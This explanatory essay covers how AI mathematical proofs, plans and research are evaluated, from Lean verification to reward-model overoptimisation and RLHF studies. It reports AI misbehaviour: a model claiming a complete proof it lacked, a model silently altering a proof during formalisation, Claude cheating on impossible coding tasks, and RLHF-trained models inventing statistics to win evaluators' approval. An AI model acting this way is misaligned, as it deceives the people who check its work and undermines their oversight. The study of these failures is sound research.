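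The grading in the second batch did not reward systems for admitting failure. Three systems failed on the problem about randomly disturbed equations. Two of them acknowledged gaps in their arguments, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed a complete proof, and all three solutions got the verdict "reject". ChatGPT's prompt, which OpenAI had supplied, told it not to return until it had a complete proof. A false claim of success takes referees more time than an acknowledged failure because they have to find the error themselves.

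First Proof (2026) announced on 14 October that it had introduced negative scores for wrong proofs in the third batch, to encourage systems to give no answer rather than an incorrect one. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* that scores ran from −1 to 1, with zero for declining a problem and a pass mark of 0.5.

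Suppose a system has probability p of being right, and that a right proof scores 1 and a wrong one −1. Its expected score for answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining to answer scores zero. A system then maximizes its expected score by declining any problem it is more likely to get wrong than right. If a wrong answer lost three points instead, the system should answer only when it has more than a 75% chance of being right. Both cases require the system to have a good idea of when it is wrong.

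Averaging scores also gives more weight to a single objection than a majority vote does. If two referees score a proof 1 and a third finds a fatal error and scores it −1, the average is 0.33 and the proof fails. That suits mathematics, where one real gap invalidates a proof no matter how many people missed it.

Five systems took part, and 30 reviewers again met for two days. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) page, the reviewers gave separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution of earlier work. ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working without a harness, solved seven for $36. Two other systems solved four and three, and a system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, solved none. Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined five problems, which saved the reviewers from reading up to five wrong proofs.

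Each problem was solved correctly by at least one system, the first time this had happened for a batch under formal grading. But reviewers found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions also got negative average scores for exposition. Between June and October, the cost of running OpenAI's model on ten problems fell by more than two-thirds, while grading still took 30 experts two days. Jiang and colleagues' own system, Ansatz, was marked as passing all ten problems in the second batch, but by AI verifiers rather than referees.

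### What a computer can check

*Formal verification* can take over much of the referees' work. Somebody writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called a kernel checks that every step follows from the stated assumptions. Lean is the best-known such language among the AI companies' recent releases. A proof in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even looks like this:

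```lean
theorem even_sum (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) :=
  Even.add ha hb
```

The first line states the theorem that if a and b are even natural numbers, then a + b is even. The second line proves this by applying a fact from Lean's shared library. If that line were wrong, Lean would reject it. But Lean lets people write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, so a reviewer has to confirm that the finished version contains no `sorry` and no extra assumptions.

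A proof that passes these checks has no logical gaps, however long it is. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that passing shows only that the formal statement follows from the declared logic, assumptions and library. People still have to decide whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem, whether the result is new, and whether it matters.

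Changing one word in a formal statement can turn an open problem into an easy theorem. The twin prime conjecture says that for every number there is a larger number p such that p is prime *and* p + 2 is prime. If a translator writes "or" instead of "and", the statement follows immediately from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would accept a proof of the altered statement, and only a person who read the statement would notice that it was the wrong theorem.

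Formal verification reduces what people have to read from the whole proof to the statement and the definitions it relies on. For a theorem about sums of even numbers, that is one line, but a statement about fluids or quantum fields can depend on many definitions, and somebody could have translated any of them wrongly. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) is a benchmark for reviewing whether Lean projects match the mathematics they are supposed to express.

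Lean also can't check whether a result is new. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had instead found existing papers that solved them (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Thomas Bloom, who maintains the database of Erdős problems, had listed them as open because he didn't know of those papers, and he called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". Even if Lean had verified proofs of all ten, the claim would still have been wrong. By contrast, Bloom called ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026 "big news", although none had been peer reviewed at that point.

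### One theorem, two proofs

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released what it said was a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and OpenAI's result is that a flow that starts smooth can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The release included a long written proof and a version in Lean.

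The Lean version doesn't show that the written proof was right, although many readers took it as evidence of that. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) explain why in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*. Their simplest example is the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write the argument in Lean. At x = 0, that factorisation gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. The model switched to the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without saying so, and returned a valid proof that Lean accepted, even though the written proof was still wrong.

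The same thing can happen whenever the only test is whether Lean accepts the result. An AI system uses the written proof as a guide, drafts a Lean version, and revises it until Lean accepts it. If a step in the written proof fails, the easiest way to succeed is to replace it with one that works, and the procedure doesn't record the change.

Bastounis and colleagues found two such differences in the Navier–Stokes release by comparing the written proof with the code, partly with GPT-6 Astra's help:

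- One lemma controls how sharply the solution of an equation can vary, using information about how sharply its input varies. To control m derivatives of the solution, the written proof uses m + 4 derivatives of the input and the Lean code uses m + 5. Lean therefore verified a weaker result than the one in the paper.
- A later step limits the effect of pressure far from the centre of the flow. The written proof gives a limit that depends on one measure of the fluid's velocity. The limit in the Lean code also depends on how quickly the velocity changes from place to place, and the code reaches it by a different argument.

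Neither example shows an error in the written proof, and Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether it is correct. In their view, the Lean code shows that the theorem is true, but mathematicians should still give the written proof the same scrutiny as any other. They expect to find more mismatches, though confirming each one takes a lot of careful manual checking.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the problem but differs from the accompanying paper. The mismatch is unlikely to be fatal, according to the article. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two different proofs.

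OpenAI's reply is consistent with what Bastounis and colleagues found. A reader who only wants to know whether the equations can blow up can rely on the Lean version, provided experts confirm its main statement. But a mathematician who wants to use the lemma with m + 4 derivatives in new work must verify the argument by hand, because it has not been checked by computer.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, and that doing so is in a precise sense harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will stop. Like Rice's theorem for code, this result rules out a method that works in every case, but a faithful translation of a particular paper may still be possible.

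### Hundreds of proofs at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems and that an average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. One result was a major advance towards the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich said that a person who had proved this result would have won a Fields Medal immediately.

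If referees spent as long on each manuscript as First Proof's referees did on each solution, checking the manuscripts would take nearly 9,000 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. This estimate is probably too low, because First Proof capped solutions at 12 pages and its referees could compare them with known proofs.

OpenAI has formalised many of the proofs in Lean and says it will add more. Human readers have to check the rest. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that three manuscripts had been withdrawn, none of which had a Lean proof, leaving 719. So few withdrawals would be reassuring only if mathematicians had read most of the manuscripts, because an error in a proof that nobody has checked would not lead to a withdrawal.

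The number of attempts also affects what share of the released proofs are wrong. Suppose the model solved 350 of the 4,000 problems and wrote a plausible but wrong proof for each of the others. If whatever process selected the proofs for release wrongly accepted 1% of the bad ones, about 37 would get through, and roughly 9% of the released results would be wrong. If it wrongly accepted 5%, the share would be about 34%. These figures are invented, and a model that often admitted failure would do much better. But according to thezvi, the model was instructed to resolve the problem and present a full solution even if the problem was open, which discouraged it from admitting failure. First Proof's negative scoring was meant to encourage models to admit failure.

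OpenAI said it had followed the recommendations of an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study. It published the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing used and the number of problems attempted, and set up a procedure for correcting papers. It also promised better citations and clearer writing in future releases. But it did not follow all of the recommendations. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that it left out the computing time for specific problems and the prompts it used.

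OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one AI agent answering one prompt. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, objected that nobody outside OpenAI could confirm how the model had produced the results, and he advised treating such claims as unverified until people could use the model and replicate them. Lean can't confirm these claims either, because it checks whether a proof is valid, not how many attempts the model needed or how much people guided it.

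Understanding the proofs may take longer than confirming them. At a Royal Society meeting in London on 29 October, many mathematicians complained that AI companies had flooded the field with papers that people can hardly follow. Terence Tao, a Fields Medallist, had argued in a lecture earlier that month that solving problems is only a means to broader ends. A verified proof that nobody understands shows that a theorem is true but gives mathematicians few ideas for their next problem.

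On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results and released the model's output for two of them. The third addresses another Millennium Prize problem, which concerns Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. OpenAI says its model has proved that the theory "exists", meaning that it has a sound mathematical foundation, but has not released the 1,147-page proof. A committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with the proof and has said it first wants "to be convinced that it is correct".

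First Proof's referees together spent about 12 hours on a solution of up to 12 pages, or at least an hour per page. At an hour per page, checking the Yang–Mills proof would take one person about 29 working weeks, or five people working full time nearly six weeks.

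## Judging plans and long agent tasks

How good a plan is depends partly on what happens after somebody carries it out, whereas a proof's correctness doesn't change during the weeks physicists spend reading it.

Suppose a hospital asks an AI system for a plan to halve its waiting list in two years, and the system suggests opening clinics on Saturdays and buying a second scanner. An evaluator can check the costs today but has to wait for the result, and never sees how a different plan would have done. A mild winter could make a poor plan look good. A plan can also fail even when each step is sensible. If the hospital is short of beds, patients who are scanned sooner will still have to wait for one.

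An evaluator can learn little about a plan's quality from one result. If good plans succeed 60% of the time and bad ones 40%, a success raises the chance that a plan was good from 50% to only 60%. Telling good plans from bad ones with 95% reliability would take about 65 trials of each plan. Evaluators can easily run that many in a video game but can't in a hospital.

AI *agents*, systems that work towards a goal by taking actions and choosing the next one based on the results, also leave very long records. In their survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent's errors can compound over many steps and go unnoticed between human checks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe trying to understand an incident in which OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than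 70,000 messages and files. The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. If all three worked eight hours each day, they had about seven seconds per item between them, so they could have read only a fraction closely. Anyone who judges a long task this way depends on the search or summary that selects what they read.

### Judging the result or judging each step

Evaluators can label the final result of a task (*outcome supervision*) or each step along the way (*process supervision*). Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two on grade-school mathematics problems in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). Evaluators saw a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that was false or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. The team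 collected 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions, after discarding about a fifth of its data because evaluators disagreed too often or problems were ambiguous.

The table compares four of the methods. The model made 96 attempts at each problem, and either a vote or a reward model selected one.

| What the model learned from | What selected the attempt | Wrong final answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
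|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for right final answers | Vote for the most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| People's worked solutions | Vote for the most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewards for right final answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| People's worked solutions | Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Within each pair, the error rates for final answers are close, but the models rewarded only for right answers reasoned much worse. In one problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model had to work out how many masks he uses every two days. It correctly found that he uses six a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and doubled six to get the right answer, 12. The figures for faulty reasoning are rough, since the 19.8% would be 7.9% if both evaluators had to object to a solution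 and 31.7% if one objection were enough.

A reward model trained on final answers also learned something about the steps. It agreed with the step labels 85% of the time and with the final-answer labels it was trained on 77% of the time. When Uesato and colleagues used such a reward model to guide training, instead of rewarding right answers directly, faulty reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that this may not work outside mathematics, a field in which wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. An assistant, for example, may get higher satisfaction scores by manipulating its users.

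In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems and far more labels. Evaluators recorded 1,085,590 step labels. After filtering, about 800,000 remained, covering 75,000 solutions. Before joining the main project, each evaluator had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 trial questions.

The reward model trained on these labels estimates the chance that each step is correct, then multiplies these estimates to score the whole solution. Ten steps at 98% each give a score of 82%, but if one of them drops to 10%, the score falls to about 8%. When the model chose among 1,860 attempts at each of 500 test problems, it picked a correct answer 78.2% of the time.

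On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the reward model trained on step labels chose a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for one trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two reward models were trained on different collections of solutions, so the type of label may not explain the whole gap between them. But step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment where the solutions were identical. The large reward model supplied the labels for that experiment because human labels would have cost too much.

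Lightman and colleagues think step labels work better because they show where a solution went wrong, which a single label of "wrong" does not.

### Why open-ended work lacks step labels

In both projects, the evaluators had an answer key, which nobody has for the hospital's waiting list. Uesato and colleagues gave their evaluators a full reference solution, and Lightman and colleagues gave theirs the final answer. Lightman's team also used the key to find convincing solutions with wrong answers, which were the most useful to label. In a simulation, selecting solutions this way made labeling about 2.6 times as efficient.

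Judging whether an agent's action is right is also harder than judging a line of algebra. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of an individual action is not clear-cut, so researchers have to estimate it from the outcome. But if the outcome arrives late or never, so will the labels for individual steps that depend on it.

Lightman and colleagues ran into a mild version of this problem even in mathematics. In the first phase of their project, evaluators labelled several possible next steps, and the solution continued from one they had approved. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that made hardly any progress. The team then had evaluators label complete solutions instead and stop at the first bad step.

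Researchers have found ways to produce step labels without people. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes expert labelling as difficult to scale and generates its labels automatically. In such methods, a model completes a solution many times from a given step, and the share of attempts that reach the known answer indicates how good the step was. *LeanPRM* (2026) notes that neither the OpenAI labels nor an earlier automatic method covers open-ended proofs. It gets its labels from Lean, which checks proofs and so cannot be used to judge a hospital plan.

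Completing a long agent task many times from each step would also be very expensive. Suppose a full run costs $1,500 in computing and contains 100 decisions worth judging. Eight continuations from each decision, averaging half a run each, would cost $600,000, and somebody would then have to judge 800 results.

Uesato and colleagues suggest using outcome labels where success can be measured reliably and completely, and step labels elsewhere. For example, a computer can measure a chip design's power consumption and area, while judging each design decision takes detailed expert knowledge. For a plan with no such measure, their advice implies using step labels, which are also the hardest to get.

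With outcome labels, an assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction could gain by nudging them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Step labels remove this incentive if evaluators score each action on its merits, because the assistant then gets no reward for changing what users later want. But evaluators who don't understand an action may only be able to score it by its eventual results, and doing so restores the incentive.

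### Experts rating research plans

Scientists regularly judge research plans before anyone has results. Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how well two experts agreed when judging such plans in *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*. Six AI models planned a study that would use public data on gene activity to predict which lung cancer patients respond to immunotherapy. The models produced nine plans unaided and 12 as agents with a "skill package", a collection of instructions and analysis tools for medical research. The experts scored all 21 plans from one to seven without knowing how the models had produced them.

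The plans made with the skill package scored 5.50 on average and the others 5.11, a difference of 0.39 points. But the two experts' scores for the same plan differed by 0.67 points on average. The intraclass correlation, which measures how consistently evaluators' scores distinguish one item from another, was −0.15. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean that the scores did not reliably distinguish the plans.

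Agreement can be negative in a small sample when the plans' average scores are close together and the experts' scores for the same plan differ by more than those averages do, so a negative value doesn't mean that one expert liked what the other disliked. Agreement would probably have been higher if some of the plans had been terrible. If the true difference between the kinds of plan is as large as the observed one, a study would need about 30 plans of each kind, and 120 expert ratings, for an 80% chance of detecting it.

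Nobody checked whether the plans' proposed genes were biologically valid, so we can't tell which expert was closer to the truth. Non-experts' ratings could not stand in for the experts' ratings. With one model, Kimi K2.6, the skill package raised the scores that non-experts gave by 1.68 points but left the experts' scores unchanged. Yao and colleagues suggest that the package may have made the plans more readable without fixing the problems that experts saw. That comparison covers only three plans. The researchers work for the company that supplies the package, although they acknowledge that its apparent benefit was smaller than the noise in the expert ratings.

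### Reviewers who had already answered the question

An expert may judge a research project better after spending months on the same question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used this idea to test AI agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They found two teams whose papers for the NeurIPS conference were not yet public and gave an agent the main question from each. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other sought a way to detect changes in the data fed to a model that analyses tables. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus processors for experiments. Members of the two teams then graded its work as conference reviewers.

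They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers' own work had shown them at least one other way to approach the question, an advantage the hospital's evaluator lacks.

Much of the agents' work was competent. They fixed faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and provided code that reproduced every result. The researchers read the logs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a better story. The agents mainly failed at choosing and changing direction. The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours to explore ideas but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that signals inside the model could not help detect the change. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed tests. An evaluator who labelled one experiment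 at a time could have approved most of the work and missed these poor decisions about direction.

The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers. The agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds, and its reviews included many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. But it listed serious flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues point out that this record doesn't prove the tool can judge research, because both papers were bad and a tool that rejected everything would have done just as well.

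The human reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The low scores make it unlikely that bias alone explains the rejections. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, also had many of the same faults. Still, two questions are weak evidence about AI research in general, and newer models may do better.

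Each review needed an expert on the exact question and took days, so the study covered only two papers. Sending AI-written papers to a conference takes less work and money, because the organisers find the reviewers, who are unpaid. But a developer can submit many papers and report only those that are accepted. The company Sakana entered three AI-written papers for a workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Readers can interpret that result only because they know that Sakana entered three.

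### The price of a human yardstick

Even when success is easy to recognise, a person may have to do a task to measure how hard it is. METR measures AI agents by their *time horizon*, the length of task that an agent has a 50% chance of completing, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set to 228, including 31 that take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest.

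An error in estimating how long a task takes people changes how capable an agent appears. If METR estimated 16 hours for a task that people would finish in eight, an agent that completed it would get credit for a task twice as long.

Timing three people on each of the other 26 long tasks would take at least 624 hours. At the $125 an hour that Mercor's experts earn, that would cost $78,000, which a large laboratory could easily afford. If each task took a month of 160 working hours, the timing would take 12,480 hours and cost $1.56 million. METR is already having to move towards tasks of that length. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best agents complete almost all of its tasks.

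METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that each attempt gets a pass or fail. The method therefore needs tasks where someone can say what counts as success, which excludes much of the work that is hardest to judge.

### Errors that many papers share

Developers hope to use AI agents to research whether the next AI system is safe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. The argument concerns "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria for success. People can easily judge some fuzzy tasks, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus, but their judgement may be consistently wrong on others, such as deciding what an experiment implies about a different AI system.

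Researchers can't safely test a possibly dangerous system by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much it shows. If people consistently misjudge this evidence, training agents on their approval will teach the agents to make mistakes that people don't notice.

In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 forced them to give it up. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research can't count on this kind of correction, because people may discover the mistake only after releasing the system.

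The second part of the argument is that even sound papers can add up to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by the same AI system, each giving some evidence that its successor is safe. Suppose a reader initially thinks the successor is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each paper doubles the odds that it is safe. If the papers are independent, the chance of danger falls to about 0.1% after all ten.

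Now suppose all ten papers rely on the same assumption about how AI systems behave. After reading them, the reader still thinks there is a 10% chance that the assumption is false. If it is false, the papers provide no evidence, and the chance of danger is back at 50%.

chance of danger = 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% = about 5.1%

This 5.1% is roughly 50 times the figure for independent papers. Of those 5.1 percentage points, 5 come from the possibility that the shared assumption is false, so another hundred papers based on it would barely reduce the total. One good experiment that tested the assumption could help far more.

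Human researchers also share assumptions, but Bowkis and colleagues expect this to be a bigger problem when one model, or several trained on similar data, produces most of the research. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, AI reviewers repeated one another's criticisms far more often than human reviewers did, which gives this some support.

The evidence that people will fail to notice the errors is weaker. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, but researchers know that figure because they caught the cheating. The experts in Kirgis and colleagues' study easily rejected the agents' papers. Neither example shows whether experts would catch a mistake in a paper that looked good. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, and their claim is mostly about harder tasks in the future.

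The lung cancer study shows that experts can be inconsistent, but that isn't enough to support the argument either, because averaging more ratings would reduce random errors. The argument holds only if most experts err in the same direction, and a study without a known right answer can't reveal that.

The claim about late correction depends on how developers release new systems. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last and can be withdrawn before it does serious harm, people will discover some mistakes in time to correct them. Releasing systems this way wouldn't help with one that behaves well until it has the opportunity to cause great damage.

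Bowkis and colleagues propose testing the argument on completed projects whose results are too recent for the agents to have seen in training. They also suggest splitting long tasks into parts that are easier to judge, though some parts would still be fuzzy and somebody would have to combine the judgments. In another proposed test, similar to Leike's planted flaws but on a larger scale, one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and a second team looks for them with AI assistance.

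## What training on mistaken judgements does to a model

Training on people's approval can teach a model the mistakes they overlook, in ordinary answers as well as in safety research. Suppose evaluators compare answers to medical questions, and a few of the wrong answers cite studies that don't exist. Evaluators rarely have time to look up a study, so they often prefer these answers to correct ones that cite nothing. The reward model has no information about which labels are mistaken, so it learns to predict them all from features the preferred answers share, such as citing a study. When the language model invents a study during training, its answer gets a high score, and similar answers become slightly more likely. After thousands of these updates, an occasional fault can become a frequent one.

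### Random and systematic mistakes

A mistaken label does much less harm if the mistake has nothing to do with what the answers contain. Suppose evaluators press the wrong key in a third of comparisons between a right answer and a wrong one. Right answers still win two-thirds of the time, which in the reward model's formula corresponds to a lead of ln 2, or about 0.69 points. Perfect labels would give a bigger lead, but collecting more labels makes it more certain that right answers will come out ahead, just as a larger panel's vote is more reliable when each member is usually right.

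Now suppose evaluators never press the wrong key, but choose the wrong answer 60% of the time when it cites an invented study. If one comparison in ten is like this, only 6% of all labels are mistaken. But the reward model learns to score the wrong answer in those comparisons about 0.41 points (ln 1.5) higher, and more labels only make it more likely to learn this wrong ranking. A developer who compared the two error rates, 33% and 6%, would prefer the second set of labels, even though only that set trains the model to reward invented studies.

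### Choosing the best-rated of many outputs

Instead of training the language model further, a developer can have it write n outputs and keep the highest-scoring one, as in the mathematics experiments described earlier. This method, called *best-of-n* sampling, makes the effect of mistaken scores easy to calculate.

In an invented example, 70% of a model's outputs are right and score 8. Another 25% are plainly wrong and score 3. The last 5% are wrong in a way that evaluators find convincing, and they score 9. The best-rated of n independent outputs is convincingly wrong if at least one of them is, which has probability 1 − 0.95^n. It is plainly wrong only if all n are, which has probability 0.25^n, and in the remaining cases it is right.

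| Outputs to choose from | Chosen output is right | Plainly wrong | Convincingly wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 25% | 5% | 6.8 |
| 3 | 84% | 2% | 14% | 8.1 |
| 16 | 44% | 0% | 56% | 8.6 |
| 64 | 4% | 0% | 96% | 9.0 |

Choosing from three outputs helps because it removes most of the plain errors. With more outputs, hardly any plain errors remain, and the chosen output increasingly contains a convincing error instead. A developer who watched only the average score would see steady improvement.

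Random errors in the scores have a milder effect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the case in which a score is the output's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution. The share of a high score's advantage that is real is then

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If true quality and rating error have equal variance, half of the best-rated output's advantage in score is real on average. The best-rated of 3, 16 and 64 outputs would on average be about 0.6, 1.2 and 1.7 standard deviations better in true quality than a typical output. These gains are smaller than the gains in score, but the average true quality of the best-rated output does not fall as the number of outputs grows.

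### How true quality rises and then falls

Measuring this effect precisely would have taken more human labels than Gao and colleagues could afford, so they replaced the human evaluators with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They treated its scores, which they called "gold", as the truth. The model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one with the higher gold score. The team then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimized a language model against them. As optimization continued, the scores the smaller models gave the language model's answers kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

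They measured the amount of optimization with the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far the language model's outputs have moved from those of the model it started as. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the change in gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how quickly optimization improves the answers at first, and β how quickly the improvement wears off. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for example, the gain would be 0.75 at d = 1, 1 at d = 2, 0.75 at d = 3 and 0 at d = 4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held up well when they tested them up to n = 60,000.

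They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model had learned from. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model will score long answers highly even at lengths where extra text no longer helps. Length can also correlate with quality without causing it, since informative answers tend to be long but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.

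Larger reward models and more labels reduced the problem, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model had no measurable benefit over stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Under some simplifying assumptions, they calculated that collecting fresh labels and training a new reward model in each of k rounds should add βd log k to the final gold score.

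Every label in this experiment was correct by definition, so mistaken evaluators did not cause the fall in true quality. Gao and colleagues name this lack of labelling errors as the main limitation of their work, because real evaluators sometimes choose answers that only appear to be what they want. Such mistakes would lower true quality further and make fresh labels less useful, since the same evaluators would probably approve the same convincing errors in every round.

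Some newer methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that quality, measured by GPT-4's preferences, also rises and then falls with these methods, and that the formula for reinforcement learning fits them too.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested newer models and random label errors. They trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons supplied by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The highest gold score that best-of-n could reach grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), 500 times as many comparisons would increase it by only about 40%.

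In a second version of the experiment, Aouad and colleagues drew the labels at random, with errors more likely when two answers were close in quality. This changed 33.6% of the labels. The same trend appeared but fitted the data less tightly. The researchers suspect that the noise takes more labels to average out. The result supports the view that a developer can overcome random errors by paying for more labels. The experiment didn't test systematic errors, because the flipped labels didn't favour a particular style of answer.

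### Evaluators judge a model before and after training

A language model can exploit a reward model's errors without fooling people, for example by producing padded or strange text that anybody would reject. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, therefore had people judge the same model before and after RLHF.

The researchers used two tasks. In the first, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage and three minutes to judge each answer, which wasn't long enough to read the whole passage. In the second task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and could write tests and run it. The researchers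 had dropped applicants who did badly or carelessly in a practice round, and paid more for correct verdicts. Evaluators didn't know which version of the model had written an output.

The team tried three sources of reward:

- For the passages, a task-specific reward model learned from people's judgements of similar arguments.
- Also for the passages, a general reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots' replies.
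- For programming, there were too few human labels to train a reward model, so a program earned a reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This imitated the evaluators, who in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

Training made evaluators approve more of the outputs in all three cases, but the outputs were hardly more often correct.

| | Passages, task-specific reward | Passages, general reward | Programming |
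|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' error rate after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| False acceptance before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False acceptance after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, evaluators judging the trained model were wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin.

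To measure false acceptance, Wen and colleagues asked evaluators how confident they were that each output was correct, on a five-step scale from 0 to 100%, and counted anything above 50% as acceptance. The reference answers for the passages came from three to five people with no time limit, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests, 34 on average. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions it failed.

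Evaluators used the full three minutes on the passages for both versions of the model and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they had not become lazier. A few gullible people can't explain the result either, because between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more errors after the model was trained.

Before training, the model's wrong answers were often easy to recognise because, for example, it argued for option A and then for option B. After training, it argued consistently for one option. It invented evidence both before and after training, but the evidence it invented afterwards was more convincing. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree. It also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong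 option.

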